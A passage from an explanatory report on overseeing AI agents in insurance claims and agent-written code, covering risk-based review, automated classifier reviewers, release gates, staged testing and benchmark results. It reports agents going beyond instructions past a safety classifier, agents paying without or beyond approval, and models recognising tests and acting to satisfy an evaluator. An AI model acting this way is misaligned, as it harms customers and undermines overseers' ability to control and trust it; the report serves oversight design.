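Suppose the agent's proposals contain errors in 2% of claims, so a day's 2,000 claims hold 40 errors. The obvious plan is for handlers to check them all. At three minutes each, that takes 100 hours a day. If they catch 60% of the errors, they find 24 and miss 16. (At the speed alleged in the Cigna lawsuit, 100 hours would have been enough for 300,000 claims.)

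Alternatively, software can send handlers only the claims most likely to be wrong. Suppose it selects 300 claims a day, or 15% of the total, and these contain 28 of the errors, or 70%. Handlers spend eight minutes on each claim and catch 85% of the errors in them, so they find about 24 and miss four. They also miss the other 12 errors, which are in claims they never open. The total missed is about 16, as in the first plan, but the reviews take only 40 hours a day. If a handler can review attentively for six hours a day, the first plan needs 17 handlers and the second needs seven.

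All these rates are assumptions, since no insurer has published measurements. The result depends most on how well the software picks the claims:

missed errors = all errors × (1 − share of errors in reviewed claims × share caught)

| Plan | Share of errors in reviewed claims | Share caught | Hours a day | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review all claims for 3 minutes | 100% | 60% | 100 | 16 |
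| The same, with handlers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers | 100% | 13.6% | 100 | 35 |
| Review 15% for 8 minutes | 70% | 85% | 40 | 16 |
| The same, with better selection | 90% | 85% | 40 | 9 |
| The same, with worse selection | 50% | 85% | 40 | 23 |
| The same, with selection no better than chance | 15% | 85% | 40 | 35 |

The selective plan misses fewer errors than the full review only if the selected claims contain more than about 71% of all errors. Useful signs of a risky claim include an unfamiliar invoice layout, a total that doesn't match the listed items, and an amount just below the payment cap. The agent's confidence alone is a weak sign.

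The calculation also treats all errors as equal. A person should still review every proposed refusal or reduction, whatever its risk score. If the agent proposes to refuse or reduce 5% of claims, those claims take up 100 of the 300 review places.

The insurer can't know what share of all errors is in the selected claims without checking some of the unselected ones. Under the basic assumptions, the 1,700 unselected claims contain 12 errors, or about 0.7%. Reviewing a random 50 of them each day, at eight minutes each, would add nearly seven hours of work a day. Over three months of working days, handlers would expect to find about 19 errors, or about 31 if the selection captured only half of all errors. One month is too short to distinguish between these two cases with much confidence.

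Fraudsters may work out which claims attract attention and design invoices that don't, but they can't predict which claims will be sampled at random. Errors found in the sample also show the insurer which warning signs to add to the software that selects claims for review.

If a storm brings in 10,000 claims in a day, the 15% that handlers review comes to 1,500, which takes 200 hours at eight minutes each. The usual seven handlers would have less than two minutes per claim if they had to finish them all that day. The insurer should decide beforehand that claims will queue, or that trained staff from other departments will help. Otherwise the handlers will rush their reviews, and the approvals will look the same in the log as any others.

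### Whether agents are too fast for human approval

Some in the industry think human approval is outdated. The insurance broker Lockton warns that human safeguards lose effectiveness when agents make transactions autonomously, and that insurers may price such business differently (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*).

The warning is convincing when people must approve individual steps. Anthropic reports that permission requests could require a developer to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off entirely.

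Most steps, however, don't need approval. For those that do, such as refusing a claim or changing a customer's bank details, the customer can usually wait an hour, so the firm doesn't need to send a refusal as soon as the agent has drafted it.

People also seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users of Claude Code reject only 3% of permission requests, but they reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work. This suggests that they read the plans, but it doesn't prove that they catch more dangers, because they may often reject a plan after changing their minds about what they want. An insurer should therefore ask a handler to approve the settlement of a claim, with its amount, recipient and reasons, rather than each tool call. The payment system must then block any payment by the agent that differs from the approved amount or recipient.

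The argument for skipping human approval to save time is strongest where delay would cause harm. A bank has only seconds to block a fraudulent instant transfer, too little time for a person to decide, whereas few decisions about a burst pipe are so urgent. The bank can only set limits beforehand, review the blocks soon afterwards and give wrongly blocked customers a quick way to reach someone.

### Automated reviewers

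Another way to keep up with an agent's speed is to have a second AI system check its actions. In August 2026 Anthropic began making this the default in Claude Code, through a feature called auto mode. Auto mode sends risky actions to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block each one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an early version with two stages. A quick filter, tuned to err towards flagging actions, still let most through, and a slower check reconsidered those it flagged. The classifier saw the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations couldn't lead it to a bad decision.

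In the test with 1,053 seeded commands, the classifier blocked 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands it missed, so they would have caught about 5% of what got past it. A person who clicks through requests behind an automated reviewer evidently adds very little.

Other results are less favourable. The early version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In the cases it missed, it usually identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. The safety firm Apollo Research later attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and it missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it. The software developer Willison considers auto mode better than constant requests for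 approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands in the main test would still have gone ahead.

Two of Anthropic's other comparisons deserve less weight. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have given the agent different work in each. In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. The newest Claude models resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks even without auto mode, so the result is better evidence of the models' resistance than of the reviewer's effectiveness.

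For claims, a second model could receive the invoice fields, the policy terms and the proposed payment, but not the agent's rationale, and calculate the amount itself. If the two amounts differed, the claim would go to a handler. However, two similar models may misread the same invoice in the same way. The insurer can test for this by counting how many seeded errors get past both. A model from another supplier might make different mistakes, but that needs testing too.

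Such a reviewer doesn't satisfy laws that require a person to decide, and Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its best use in claims is to choose which 300 files the handlers open. If it raised the share of all errors that those files contain from 70% to 90%, missed errors would fall from 16 to nine a day with no extra human work.

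## Controlling code written by agents

Code needs its own controls because a mistake, once released, can affect every claim. In the fault mentioned at the start, the insurer deducts the excess twice when it pays a claim in two instalments. A coding agent can fix this by editing one formula, but the system applies that formula to all 2,000 claims a day, including those the small-claims agent pays.

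Kainan and Hershman point out that the usual controls on code assume an author who stays with a change and can explain it. An agent's session ends, and the developer who started it may not understand the result. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. One interviewee had asked authors about their code and heard, "AI just did this and I left it like that." Of the survey respondents who compared their work now with their work before AI wrote code, 49% said authors were more often unable to explain or justify a change, and 26% said less often.

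### From ticket to production

The change starts with a written request, called a ticket. A good ticket gives the expected result in figures and lists what must stay the same. Here, a customer with an €800 loss, paid in instalments covering €500 and €300, should receive €700 in total after a €100 excess, but the system pays €600. Claims paid in a single instalment should not change. A claims specialist should write these figures and attach the current policy terms, because an agent that looks for the terms itself may find an old version. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon traced one incident on its retail site to an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says AI-written code was not involved in that incident or the others reported, although the Financial Times reported that an internal document had at first named "GenAI-assisted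 changes" as a factor in a series of them.

The agent works on a copy of the code in an isolated workspace, with made-up insurance claims and no production credentials. It saves its edit as a commit, which is a recorded set of changes with its own identifier. It then proposes to merge the commit into the insurer's shared code.

An agent that misunderstands the excess may repeat the mistake in both the formula and the tests. *Between the Commits* (2026) examines 105 occasions when an agent wrote code for one project. In 15 of them, the agent made an error that it or the developer corrected before the commit. Eight of the errors were in the tests, four were in the code, and in three cases the agent hadn't updated the tests after a correct change. The count covers only errors that were noticed, so it doesn't measure how many got through. The insurer should therefore keep some tests that the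 agent can run but not edit, with expected results that a claims specialist worked out from the policy terms.

A second developer then reviews the change. The developer who instructed the agent is in effect the author, so approving the change would mean approving their own work. Amazon told Fortune that it doesn't require senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. An EU insurer doesn't need a senior engineer's approval either, but DORA requires the approver to be independent. The code-hosting service can enforce that independence by refusing approvals from the agent's account and from the person who started the session.

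A release gate is a program that blocks a release unless it meets set conditions. For the excess fix, the gate should confirm that the tests passed on a clean machine, that an independent person approved the change, and that nobody has edited the change since. If the release goes wrong, the insurer rolls back to the previous version, which it should keep ready to run. A rollback restores the old formula in minutes but doesn't correct payments that have already gone out. The insurer can find those payments only if each claim's decision record includes the version of the calculation code used.

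### Defects and security flaws in agents' code

Current agents usually write code that works, but it is often insecure when nobody mentions security. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 programming tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. Each task describes what the software should do, and hidden tests check both function and security. Six leading agents produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure in only 25.1% of tasks.

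Every task contained a known trap, and the researchers favoured vulnerabilities in large projects that had needed long fixes, so an insurer shouldn't conclude that three-quarters of its own agents' code is insecure. The agents almost never avoided weaknesses that depended on an unstated policy, and longer sessions didn't help. Tickets should therefore include rules such as who may open a customer's medical report, for example only the handler on the case, and somebody should test that the code enforces them.

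*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports a similar gap on another benchmark, where the share of tasks that the strongest models of October 2026 passed was 38 to 44 percentage points higher for functional tests than for security tests. However, in every model family that *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) follows, the newest generation wrote more code that both worked and was secure than the first generation did.

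The evidence on ordinary defects is much less clear. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed changes that popular open-source projects had merged and checked whether a later change had to fix them within 30 days. Agents' changes needed such a fix in 3.68% of cases and people's in 2.34%. Within the same projects, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 2.4. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) used the same collection of projects but counted how often they reversed a change altogether. They reversed 6.1% of changes by OpenAI's Codex, 11.5% of those by people and 14.5% of those by an agent called Devin. The study also searched for suspicious patterns, such as passwords written into the code, and found fewer in agents' changes than in people's.

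Both studies use changes from before August 2025, so they describe much older models. Their conclusions may also depend on their methods. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analysed 854,139 lines of code in 88 ways to see whether developers had to modify agents' code sooner than people's. Code from agents that developers supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot, went unmodified for longer than human code under nearly every method. For Devin, which works alone, the result depended on the statistical method. The researchers also applied the methods of five published studies to the same data, and changing a single methodological choice was enough to shift each result.

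An insurer therefore can't look up a defect rate for agent-written code, but it can measure its own by counting, for each agent, how many changes need a fix within 30 days. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that half of the fixes came within the first week, so developers should watch a new release most closely then. They also found that most features of a change did little to predict whether it would need fixing, but a change with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds. A second reviewer is therefore worthwhile if an agent needed, say, thirty attempts to get something right.

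### Too much code for the reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%. These figures imply that about nine times as many changes went through without a human reviewer.

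The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against slower damage. That caution matters for an insurer because a company reverses a change only when someone notices the fault, and a customer who receives €100 too little may never notice. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a software vendor's older figures, in which teams that used AI heavily had 9% more bugs and spent 91% longer on reviews.

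In Newman and colleagues' survey, far more reviewers facing this load said that oversized changes had become more common (60%) than less common (13%). Reviews less thorough than they wanted had also become more common for 47% and less common for 19%, and 40% reported a rise in subtly incorrect code, against 26% who reported a fall. "They want an approval, they don't want a review," one interviewee said of code authors.

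Most of these developers had used AI to help them review code, and 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews. But those who used it found it no easier to keep up than those who didn't. Overloaded reviewers may be the most likely to use AI, so this doesn't prove that the tools fail to save time. Developers found AI more helpful when their organisation gave review proper resources and made code authors do more of the checking. Newman and colleagues recommend that code authors work through an AI review before asking a person to review the code.

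An insurer can work out how many changes its reviewers can handle and limit the agents accordingly. If ten reviewers each have three hours a day and a careful review takes half an hour, they can review 60 changes a day. If the agents produce 180 in a day, the insurer has to slow them down or decide which 120 can do without a full review.

### Matching the review to the risk

Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, a paper from June by a researcher at the technology firm DoiT International, proposes a way to make that choice in regulated firms. Software classifies each task by four things: whether the code affects a function for which the regulator requires human oversight, how close it is to customers, whether the firm can reverse the change without harming them, and how sensitive the data are. The result is one of three tiers, which run in the opposite direction to the tiers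 for agents' actions described earlier:

- In Tier 1, a person approves the agent's approach before it writes any code and authorises the release afterwards. Changing the threshold for approving loans is an example.
- In Tier 2, the agent writes and tests the code alone, and a person approves the release. This covers most other code that affects customers, such as a screen in a banking app.
- In Tier 3, the release is automatic, with monitoring afterwards. This is for internal tools.

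For an EU insurer, Tier 3 conflicts with DORA's requirement for an independent approver. The insurer might approve a narrow class of routine changes in advance, but it should ask its supervisor whether that would meet the requirement.

The software is supposed to assign code to Tier 1 whenever the right tier is uncertain or the code feeds directly into a critical function. The published rules don't always do this, because they assign any code that directly affects customers to Tier 2 before checking for uncertainty or links to critical functions. An internal program that feeds directly into loan approvals therefore gets Tier 1, while a customer-facing program that does the same gets only the lighter Tier 2. So Kang's argument that more risk never leads to less oversight fails, but a firm can fix the rules by running those two checks first.

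A type of change can move to a less strict tier after at least 20 clean releases in a row, with no anomalies, fewer than 5% of changes rejected by reviewers, and approval from compliance staff. It moves to a stricter tier immediately after an anomaly or security incident, or when the rules, the scope or the code's links to critical functions change. It is sensible to make oversight harder to relax than to tighten, but 20 releases is a weak test. A type of change that goes wrong one time in 20 has a 36% chance of getting through 20 releases without a fault. A low rejection rate is ambiguous for the same reason as a low override rate.

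Kang estimates, from a model rather than a trial at a firm, that the scheme preserves 84% to 97% of the speed of working without such controls. For the central estimate of 91%, Kang assumes that 70% of changes fall into Tier 3 and 10% into Tier 1. For a team that maintains claims and premium calculations, half of changes might belong in Tier 1 and a fifth in Tier 3. Under Kang's assumptions about the speed of each tier, that team would keep about 73% of its speed.

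### Zafin's study of its own product

The closest thing to field evidence comes from Zafin, a Canadian company that makes pricing software for banks. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (Daya, Dunlap and colleagues, 2026) describes how Zafin used AIOS, its platform for managing agents, on 49 real feature requests. Thirty were for a complex pricing system and 19 were for an application that bankers use to negotiate deals. Each agent had its own identity and limited access. People could review the work at the intake, plan and result stages, and the agent could stop to ask a question.

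Developers estimated how much effort AIOS saved on each request, from design to production, and team leaders checked the estimates. The average saving was 38% for the pricing system, 76% for the negotiation application and 53% overall. People had to step in to steer or correct the work an average of 2.9 times per request (median two).

The number of interventions is probably more reliable than the savings, because it is a count. The savings depend on a guess about how long the work would otherwise have taken, and such guesses can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced developers took 19% longer with the AI tools of the time but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. It is also a little suspicious that all 49 requests showed a saving.

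All six authors work for Zafin, which has an interest in the result. They acknowledge that they didn't measure code quality, so a bank can't tell whether the faster work produced more faults. They write that governance controls "remained intact", but don't say how many problems those controls caught. The study does show that a financial software firm can run agents on large production systems with several human review points and still believe it is saving time.

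### Linking a change to the sessions behind it

When someone questions a change a year later, the commit shows which lines changed but not which agent changed them or what that agent had read. Agentic Process Evidence, Kainan and Hershman's design, adds a signed statement that links each commit to the agent sessions that affected it. The table shows the statement's main fields for the excess fix.

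| Field | Content for the excess fix |
|---|---|
| Subject | The commit's identifier |
| Providers | The harness, the agent and the model, with versions |
| Session logs | The location and hash of each session's log |
| Tools | The tools the agent used |
| Context | The policies and guidelines the agent received, with their hashes |
| Requirements | The ticket |
| Owner and reviewers | The person accountable for the change and the people who checked it |
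| Result and times | "Completed", with start and end |

Before releasing a commit, the release gate looks up the commit's statement. It checks that an authorised signer produced the statement, that the statement names this commit, and that every session log still matches its hash. It then applies the firm's own rules, for example that the model must be on an approved list and a person must have reviewed the change. A missing statement or a failed check blocks the release. A second AI model can also read the logs and judge what simple comparisons cannot, such as whether the agent stuck to its task, but its verdict may be wrong.

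If the insurer learns that an attacker has compromised a connector, it can also search the statements for every session that used the connector and find the affected commits.

In Kainan and Hershman's example profile for a developer working with an agent, the same person is both owner and reviewer. The gate would accept this unless the insurer adds a rule that the two must differ. Developers often rewrite commits before merging, which changes the commits' identifiers, so Kainan and Hershman want each statement to name the commit that reaches the main branch. In practice, the gate therefore has to check the statement at release rather than at merging. Without results from live use, nobody yet knows how often such a gate would block good changes or miss bad ones.

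### A wrong line that passes its tests

Suppose the agent fixes the double excess by replacing one formula, and these policies pay at most €1,000 for damaged flooring after deducting the excess.

- Old formula: payment = min(instalment − excess, limit − already paid)
- Agent's formula: payment = min(loss to date, limit) − excess − already paid
- Correct formula: payment = min(loss to date − excess, limit) − already paid

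The agent's version solves the problem in the ticket. The customer with the €800 loss gets €400 and then €300, which is the right total. But the new formula applies the limit before the excess instead of after it. A customer with a €1,300 loss should get €1,000 (1,300 − 100 is €1,200, which the limit reduces to €1,000), but the formula pays €900. All 40 existing tests and the three that the agent wrote pass, because every test uses a loss below €1,000.

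If 3% of the 2,000 daily claims exceed the limit by at least €100, the insurer underpays 60 customers a day by a total of €6,000. They would be unlikely to complain, since the payment letter mentions both a limit and an excess.

| Control | Would it catch the error? |
|---|---|
| The agent's own tests | No, because none has a loss above the limit |
| A second developer's review | Only if the reviewer knows or checks the order in the policy terms |
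| A claims specialist's tests | Yes, if one has a loss above the limit |
| Rerunning past claims with both formulas | Yes, if some of them exceeded the limit |
| A release gate that checks signed statements | Only if it requires the agent to have read the policy terms and the agent hadn't |

Rerunning past claims is the most dependable of these, because nobody has to think of the right case beforehand. The insurer takes the last 40,000 claims, calculates each payment with the old and the new formula in a test system, and lists the differences. The change requested in the ticket should only raise payments, so if the list shows about 1,200 that fall, the gate can block the release before anyone understands why. The method can't catch an error in a situation that doesn't appear in the past claims, such as a new type of policy, so the specialist's tests are still needed.

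The insurer has to make this check compulsory for any code that affects what customers receive. Kang's published rules might not put the formula in the strictest tier. If the formula handles personal data and sits in a shared library labelled by its owners as affecting customers only indirectly, the software assigns it to Tier 2 without checking whether claim payments depend on it. Nobody would then review the agent's approach before it wrote the code.

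If the error gets through and the insurer notices it after ten working days, it can roll back the formula at once, but it still owes 600 customers €100 each. The rollback also brings back the double excess. Even after a correct fix, the insurer has to find and repay everyone who was underpaid because of the original fault, but the ticket covered only the code change.

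## Testing before launch, widening use in stages and getting independent assurance

An insurer has to test an AI agent in several ways before it handles money, and then give it real claims a few at a time. Rerunning past claims exposes a wrong formula because a formula gives the same answer every time, but an agent may give different answers to the same claim. It can also misread an invoice, follow a fraudster's instructions or pay twice when a connection fails.

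### Six stages from past claims to full release

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend deploying agents in phases. An agent gets more access and autonomy as it produces good results, and loses them after failures. The table applies this approach to the small-claims agent, using illustrative figures. A serious failure here means money sent to the wrong person, personal data sent to someone with no right to it, or an action outside the agent's permissions.

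| Stage | Entry | Exit | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past claims | The insurer has fixed the pass marks and set aside claims the developers haven't seen | At most 4 wrong results in 1,000 claims and no serious failure | A fifth wrong result; after a fix, the insurer uses new claims |
| Hostile inputs | The test system enforces the same limits as the live one | No attack gets money, data or a letter past the limits | Any success; the insurer tightens the limits and repeats the replay |
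| Fault injection | Testers can make each connected system fail on command | Every fault ends in one correct payment or a handover to staff, with a full log | A double payment, a lost claim or a gap in the log |
| Shadow mode | The agent can read live claims but change nothing | Specialists find it wrong in under 1% of claims over 20 working days | A higher rate, or a type of claim missing from the replay |
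| Small live group | Staff have practised stopping the agent and cancelling payments | 3,000 claims, at 100 a day, without a serious failure | One serious failure, or an error rate of 1% or more |
| Wider release | The insurer has waited for complaints from the live group | Two weeks of steady results at 25%, then 50%, then all eligible claims | Worse results; the agent returns to the last share that worked, or to shadow mode if nobody knows the cause |

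Some of these conditions are absolute. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from the benchmarking organisation MLCommons, calls such conditions floors, meaning that an agent that fails one doesn't pass, however good its average.

For the replay, the insurer needs claims with known right answers. Its old decisions are a poor answer key because handlers make mistakes. Test designers make mistakes too. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark*, a page about a set of 50 airline-service tasks, only 26 remained after the removal of those with wrong answer keys, unclear instructions or similar faults. Two specialists should therefore decide each test claim separately and then settle their differences. At ten minutes each per claim, 1,000 claims would take about 330 hours of their combined time. The insurer can reuse the set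 for later models as long as the developers see only the score. If the developers study the failures and adjust the agent, the insurer needs new claims.

When testers run an agent on past claims, there is also no customer to answer its questions. If the agent asks for a sharper photograph, testers need a stand-in for the customer, often a second language model.

*FraudBench* (2026) is a useful guide for designing the hostile inputs. It tests banking agents against fraudsters who adapt their approach, and gives the agents 17 tools, including ones for transfers and PIN changes. *FraudBench* describes identity verification as the most important control, because account takeover depends on whether the agent checks the caller properly. Attackers targeting a claims agent would try hiding text in invoices, splitting invoices and asking for payment into a new account. Testers should also repeat the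 earlier check that the systems refuse every forbidden action, since the limits have to hold even when an attack on the model succeeds.

Honest customers can also confuse an agent just by wording a request differently. Princeton University's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* measures how well agents maintain their accuracy when conditions change, with a top score of 1. The eight highest-ranked agents scored at least 0.97 when tools failed, but as low as 0.84 when testers reworded the prompts.

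Fault injection means breaking parts of the test system on purpose. For example, testers might make the payment system accept a €330 payment and then time out before it replies. The agent can't tell whether the money went out, so it tries again and the customer gets €660. Testers should look for this error in the balances, not in the agent's messages. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), the software company Salesforce's test of sales and service agents, describes an agent that put a $15.50 purchase through twice. The agent passed the checks on its reply, its actions and their order, and the mistake showed only in the customer's loyalty balance, which was 310 points instead of 155.

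In shadow mode the agent works on live claims while handlers decide them as usual. The handlers mustn't see the agent's answers, or they may start to copy them. Suppose the agent and the handlers disagree on 80 of 2,000 claims in a day, and specialists find that the agent was wrong on 15 of the 80. Its error rate is then at least 0.75%, because the agent and the handler may have made the same error on other claims. The insurer can find those errors only by checking a random sample of the claims on which both agreed. Shadow mode can't show how customers react, because they never hear from the agent.

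The insurer should choose the live group at random from the claims the agent may handle, since hand-picked easy claims would reveal little about the rest. It should also change one thing at a time. If it raises the number of claims and the payment cap together and errors increase, it won't know which change to reverse.

### How many tests are enough

If an agent passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is roughly 3 / *n*. This is the same formula used earlier to sample for unlogged changes.

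A run of 300 tests without a failure shows a failure rate below about 1%. At 2,000 claims a day, that still allows up to 20 failures a day. Showing a rate below 0.1%, or up to two failures a day, takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. Each failure during testing raises the number of tests needed.

| Failures found | Tests needed to show a rate below 1% | Tests needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
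|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,300 |
| 4 | 913 | about 9,200 |

Before testing starts, the insurer has to set how many tests it will run and how many failures it will allow. Otherwise it can keep testing until it passes by luck.

A short test can also reject a good agent. An agent that fails on 0.2% of claims has only a 55% chance of getting through 300 claims without a failure, but a 95% chance of passing the 1,000-claim replay in the table, which allows four failures.

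The formula doesn't work for repeats of the same claim, because they aren't independent. Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, had four models attempt 25 single-assignment banking tasks eight times each. The best, GPT-6.1 Sol, fully passed 110 of 200 attempts, or 55%. If the attempts had been 200 different tasks, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 48% and 62%. Because there were only 25 tasks, Rupawalla puts the range at 39.5% to 70%. An insurer likewise learns much less from running 30 claims ten times each than from running 300 claims once.

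Small risks of failure add up over a long task. If a claim takes 20 steps and each step succeeds 99.5% of the time, independently of the others, all 20 succeed about 90% of the time (0.995²⁰). At 2,000 claims a day, about 190 would contain at least one failed step. For 99% of claims to have no failed steps, each step would have to succeed 99.95% of the time.

Results from *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test built by researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities, fit this arithmetic closely. GPT-5.6 Sol judged 95.5% of individual policy rules correctly. With about 23 rules per claim, about 35% of claims would be free of mistakes if errors were independent. The measured share was 37%.

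### What agents score on insurance and office work

Several other public tests resemble parts of a claims agent's job. *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) had models help a simulated underwriter with commercial policies. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, runs AutomationBench-AA, a set of simulated office workflows. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) introduced τ-Banking, in which an agent must find a bank's rules among 698 internal documents before it can serve a customer. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports scores on τ-Banking.

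| Test | Work | Correct in a single run | Correct in repeated runs | Distance from live work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *InsClaimBench* | 3,780 motor, property and health claims | 48–73% (decision and amount) | Not measured | Synthetic text files, no tools |
| Dsouza and colleagues | 300 underwriting tasks | 30% to about 90% | Up to 20% lower | Simulated underwriter, models from 2025 |
| Rupawalla | 50 banking tasks | 34–55% | 0–32% of tasks in all eight runs | Two simulated banks |
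| Banerjee and colleagues | 555 sales and service tasks | 64–84% | 78% in all three runs, for the best system | Simulated customers and records |
| Artificial Analysis | 657 office workflows | 42% for GPT-6 Astra, 32% for Claude Fable 5.1 | Not reported | Simulated applications |
| *Learning on the Job* | 97 banking service tasks | About 25%, or 40% with the right documents supplied | Not given | Simulated customers, older models |

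The claims test is the closest to the small-claims agent. The six models tested chose correctly between paying and refusing in 74% to 80% of claims, but did worse when they also had to get the amount right. Four claims experts scored above 96% on both the decision and the amount in a sample of the cases. The comparison favours the experts because they had the list of rules, while the models decided on payment without it. None of the six models was among the strongest available by December 2026.

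In 48% to 67% of claims, a model reached the right pay-or-refuse decision despite misjudging at least one rule. A replay that checks only the outcome would count these as successes, although the same misjudgement might change the outcome of the next claim. Models also made mistakes in updating the payment when a fact changed. Even when they judged every changed rule correctly and had the original amount right, they got the new amount wrong in 9% to 19% of cases. An insurer can build similar pairs from its own claims by changing a fact such as the date the pipe burst.

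The banking results show two failures that need different remedies. On nine tasks that required approval, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol paid without it, or paid a different amount from the one approved, in 41 of 188 attempts that made a payment. Grok 4.7 did neither in its 67 such attempts. A payment system that refuses anything but the approved amount would have blocked all 41. In 27 of 32 attempts at another task, across all four models, the agents deducted processing fees from a customer's credit and then charged the same fees again. Each action was permitted on its own, so a permission check would have allowed both. Only a test that compares the final balance with the correct one would catch the double charge. Rupawalla concludes that agents shouldn't yet handle financial workflows unsupervised, which is fair for agents with broad tools and few outside limits.

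Repeated runs show whether failures are random. In Banerjee and colleagues' test, the best system passed 85.5% of tasks on average over three rounds. If its failures were random, it would have passed 63% of tasks all three times, but it passed 78%, so its failures cluster on certain tasks. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) also warns that multiplying the single-run rate works only if the runs are independent. An insurer can use testing to identify the kinds of claims on which a system repeatedly fails and send them to staff.

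Newer models score higher on some tests. Snorkel AI's *SnorkelUnderwrite*, a later ranking for the underwriting test, puts GPT-5.4 first with 91%. But a score from another organisation's simulated company is no substitute for the replay. The small-claims agent has a narrower job and stricter limits than most of these agents, which should help it, but real customers send blurred photographs and contradictory letters that will make its work harder.

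### Models that recognise a test, and models that change

A model may behave better in a test than in live work if it can tell the two apart. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in a replayed scenario, newer Claude models attacked a software project less often than an earlier one had, but stated more often that they were being tested.

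Models also sometimes recognise tests in banking. While developing his tasks, Rupawalla saw a Gemini model split a $204 credit into two because it reasoned that "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions". In another run, an agent called an email "likely planted". The split did no harm, but a model that tries to satisfy an evaluator may act differently when it doesn't expect one. Rupawalla removed the most conspicuous clues. An insurer can do the same by building its tests from real claims, with realistic names and normal gaps between messages. Shadow mode gives a further check because the agent handles live claims. If it makes clearly more mistakes there than in a replay of similar claims, it may have recognised the replay as a test, although a change in the claims could also explain the gap.

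The second threat is that the agent changes after the test. IBM Promontory's *Beyond the Black Box*, a consultancy's guide for financial firms, warns that a supplier's unannounced update can change an agent's behaviour without leaving a clear audit trail. An insurer should lock the model version where the supplier allows it, and rerun the replay whenever it reassesses the agent after a change.

When an insurer swaps one model for another, it should compare the results of individual tasks as well as the totals. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 of 555 tasks in each of two rounds of the Salesforce test, yet 30 tasks had a different result in the second round. If 30 results change after a swap, the cause may be only this normal variation, but if 150 change, the new model works differently even if the total is the same. The insurer should read the claims whose results changed before it lets the new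 model pay anyone.

### Testing for unfair differences between customers

An agent with an acceptable overall error rate can still treat one group badly. If it is wrong on 1% of all claims but on 6% of those with handwritten invoices, customers who use small local tradesmen are affected more often. Testers can find cases where the agent reacts to a particular fact by changing only that fact and rerunning the claim, as described earlier for addresses. They can test language the same way, by rewriting a claim with spelling mistakes or in the simpler sentences of someone who learned the language late.

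Rerunning claims misses differences that come from the claims themselves, so the insurer should also compare results between groups of claimants. For the small-claims agent, the main measures are the share of claims it sends to staff, the time to payment and the share of the claimed amount it pays. The insurer has to compare similar losses, because people in older buildings have more burst pipes and longer waits for this group may reflect harder claims.

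Checking whether the agent refers one group's claims more often than another's takes more data than most firms expect. The insurer needs about 3,800 claims from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between referral rates of 12% and 10%. A group that makes up 5% of 2,000 daily claims supplies 100 a day, so the test takes 38 working days and won't fit into a 20-day shadow period. Detecting a difference between 15% and 10% takes about 700 claims from each group.

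For claims handling, it is better to compare groups' referral rates than their success rates. A common rule of thumb from US employment law flags a problem if one group's success rate is below 80% of another's. Suppose the agent pays 95% of one group's claims at once and 80% of the other's, and refers the rest to staff. The ratio of the success rates is 84%, so the agent passes, even though it refers 20% of the second group's claims and only 5% of the first's.

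Insurers often don't know a customer's ethnicity, and EU data protection law limits when they can collect it. American analysts estimate it from surnames and addresses, which works fairly well for group averages but poorly for individuals. Age, postcode and language are easier to obtain, so an insurer can start with those.

### What auditors and certificates examine

The insurer's own tests don't show whether someone with no stake in the launch would reach the same result. Only some of the usual forms of assurance involve observing the agent at work.

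| Form | Who checks | What they examine | Do they test the agent's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
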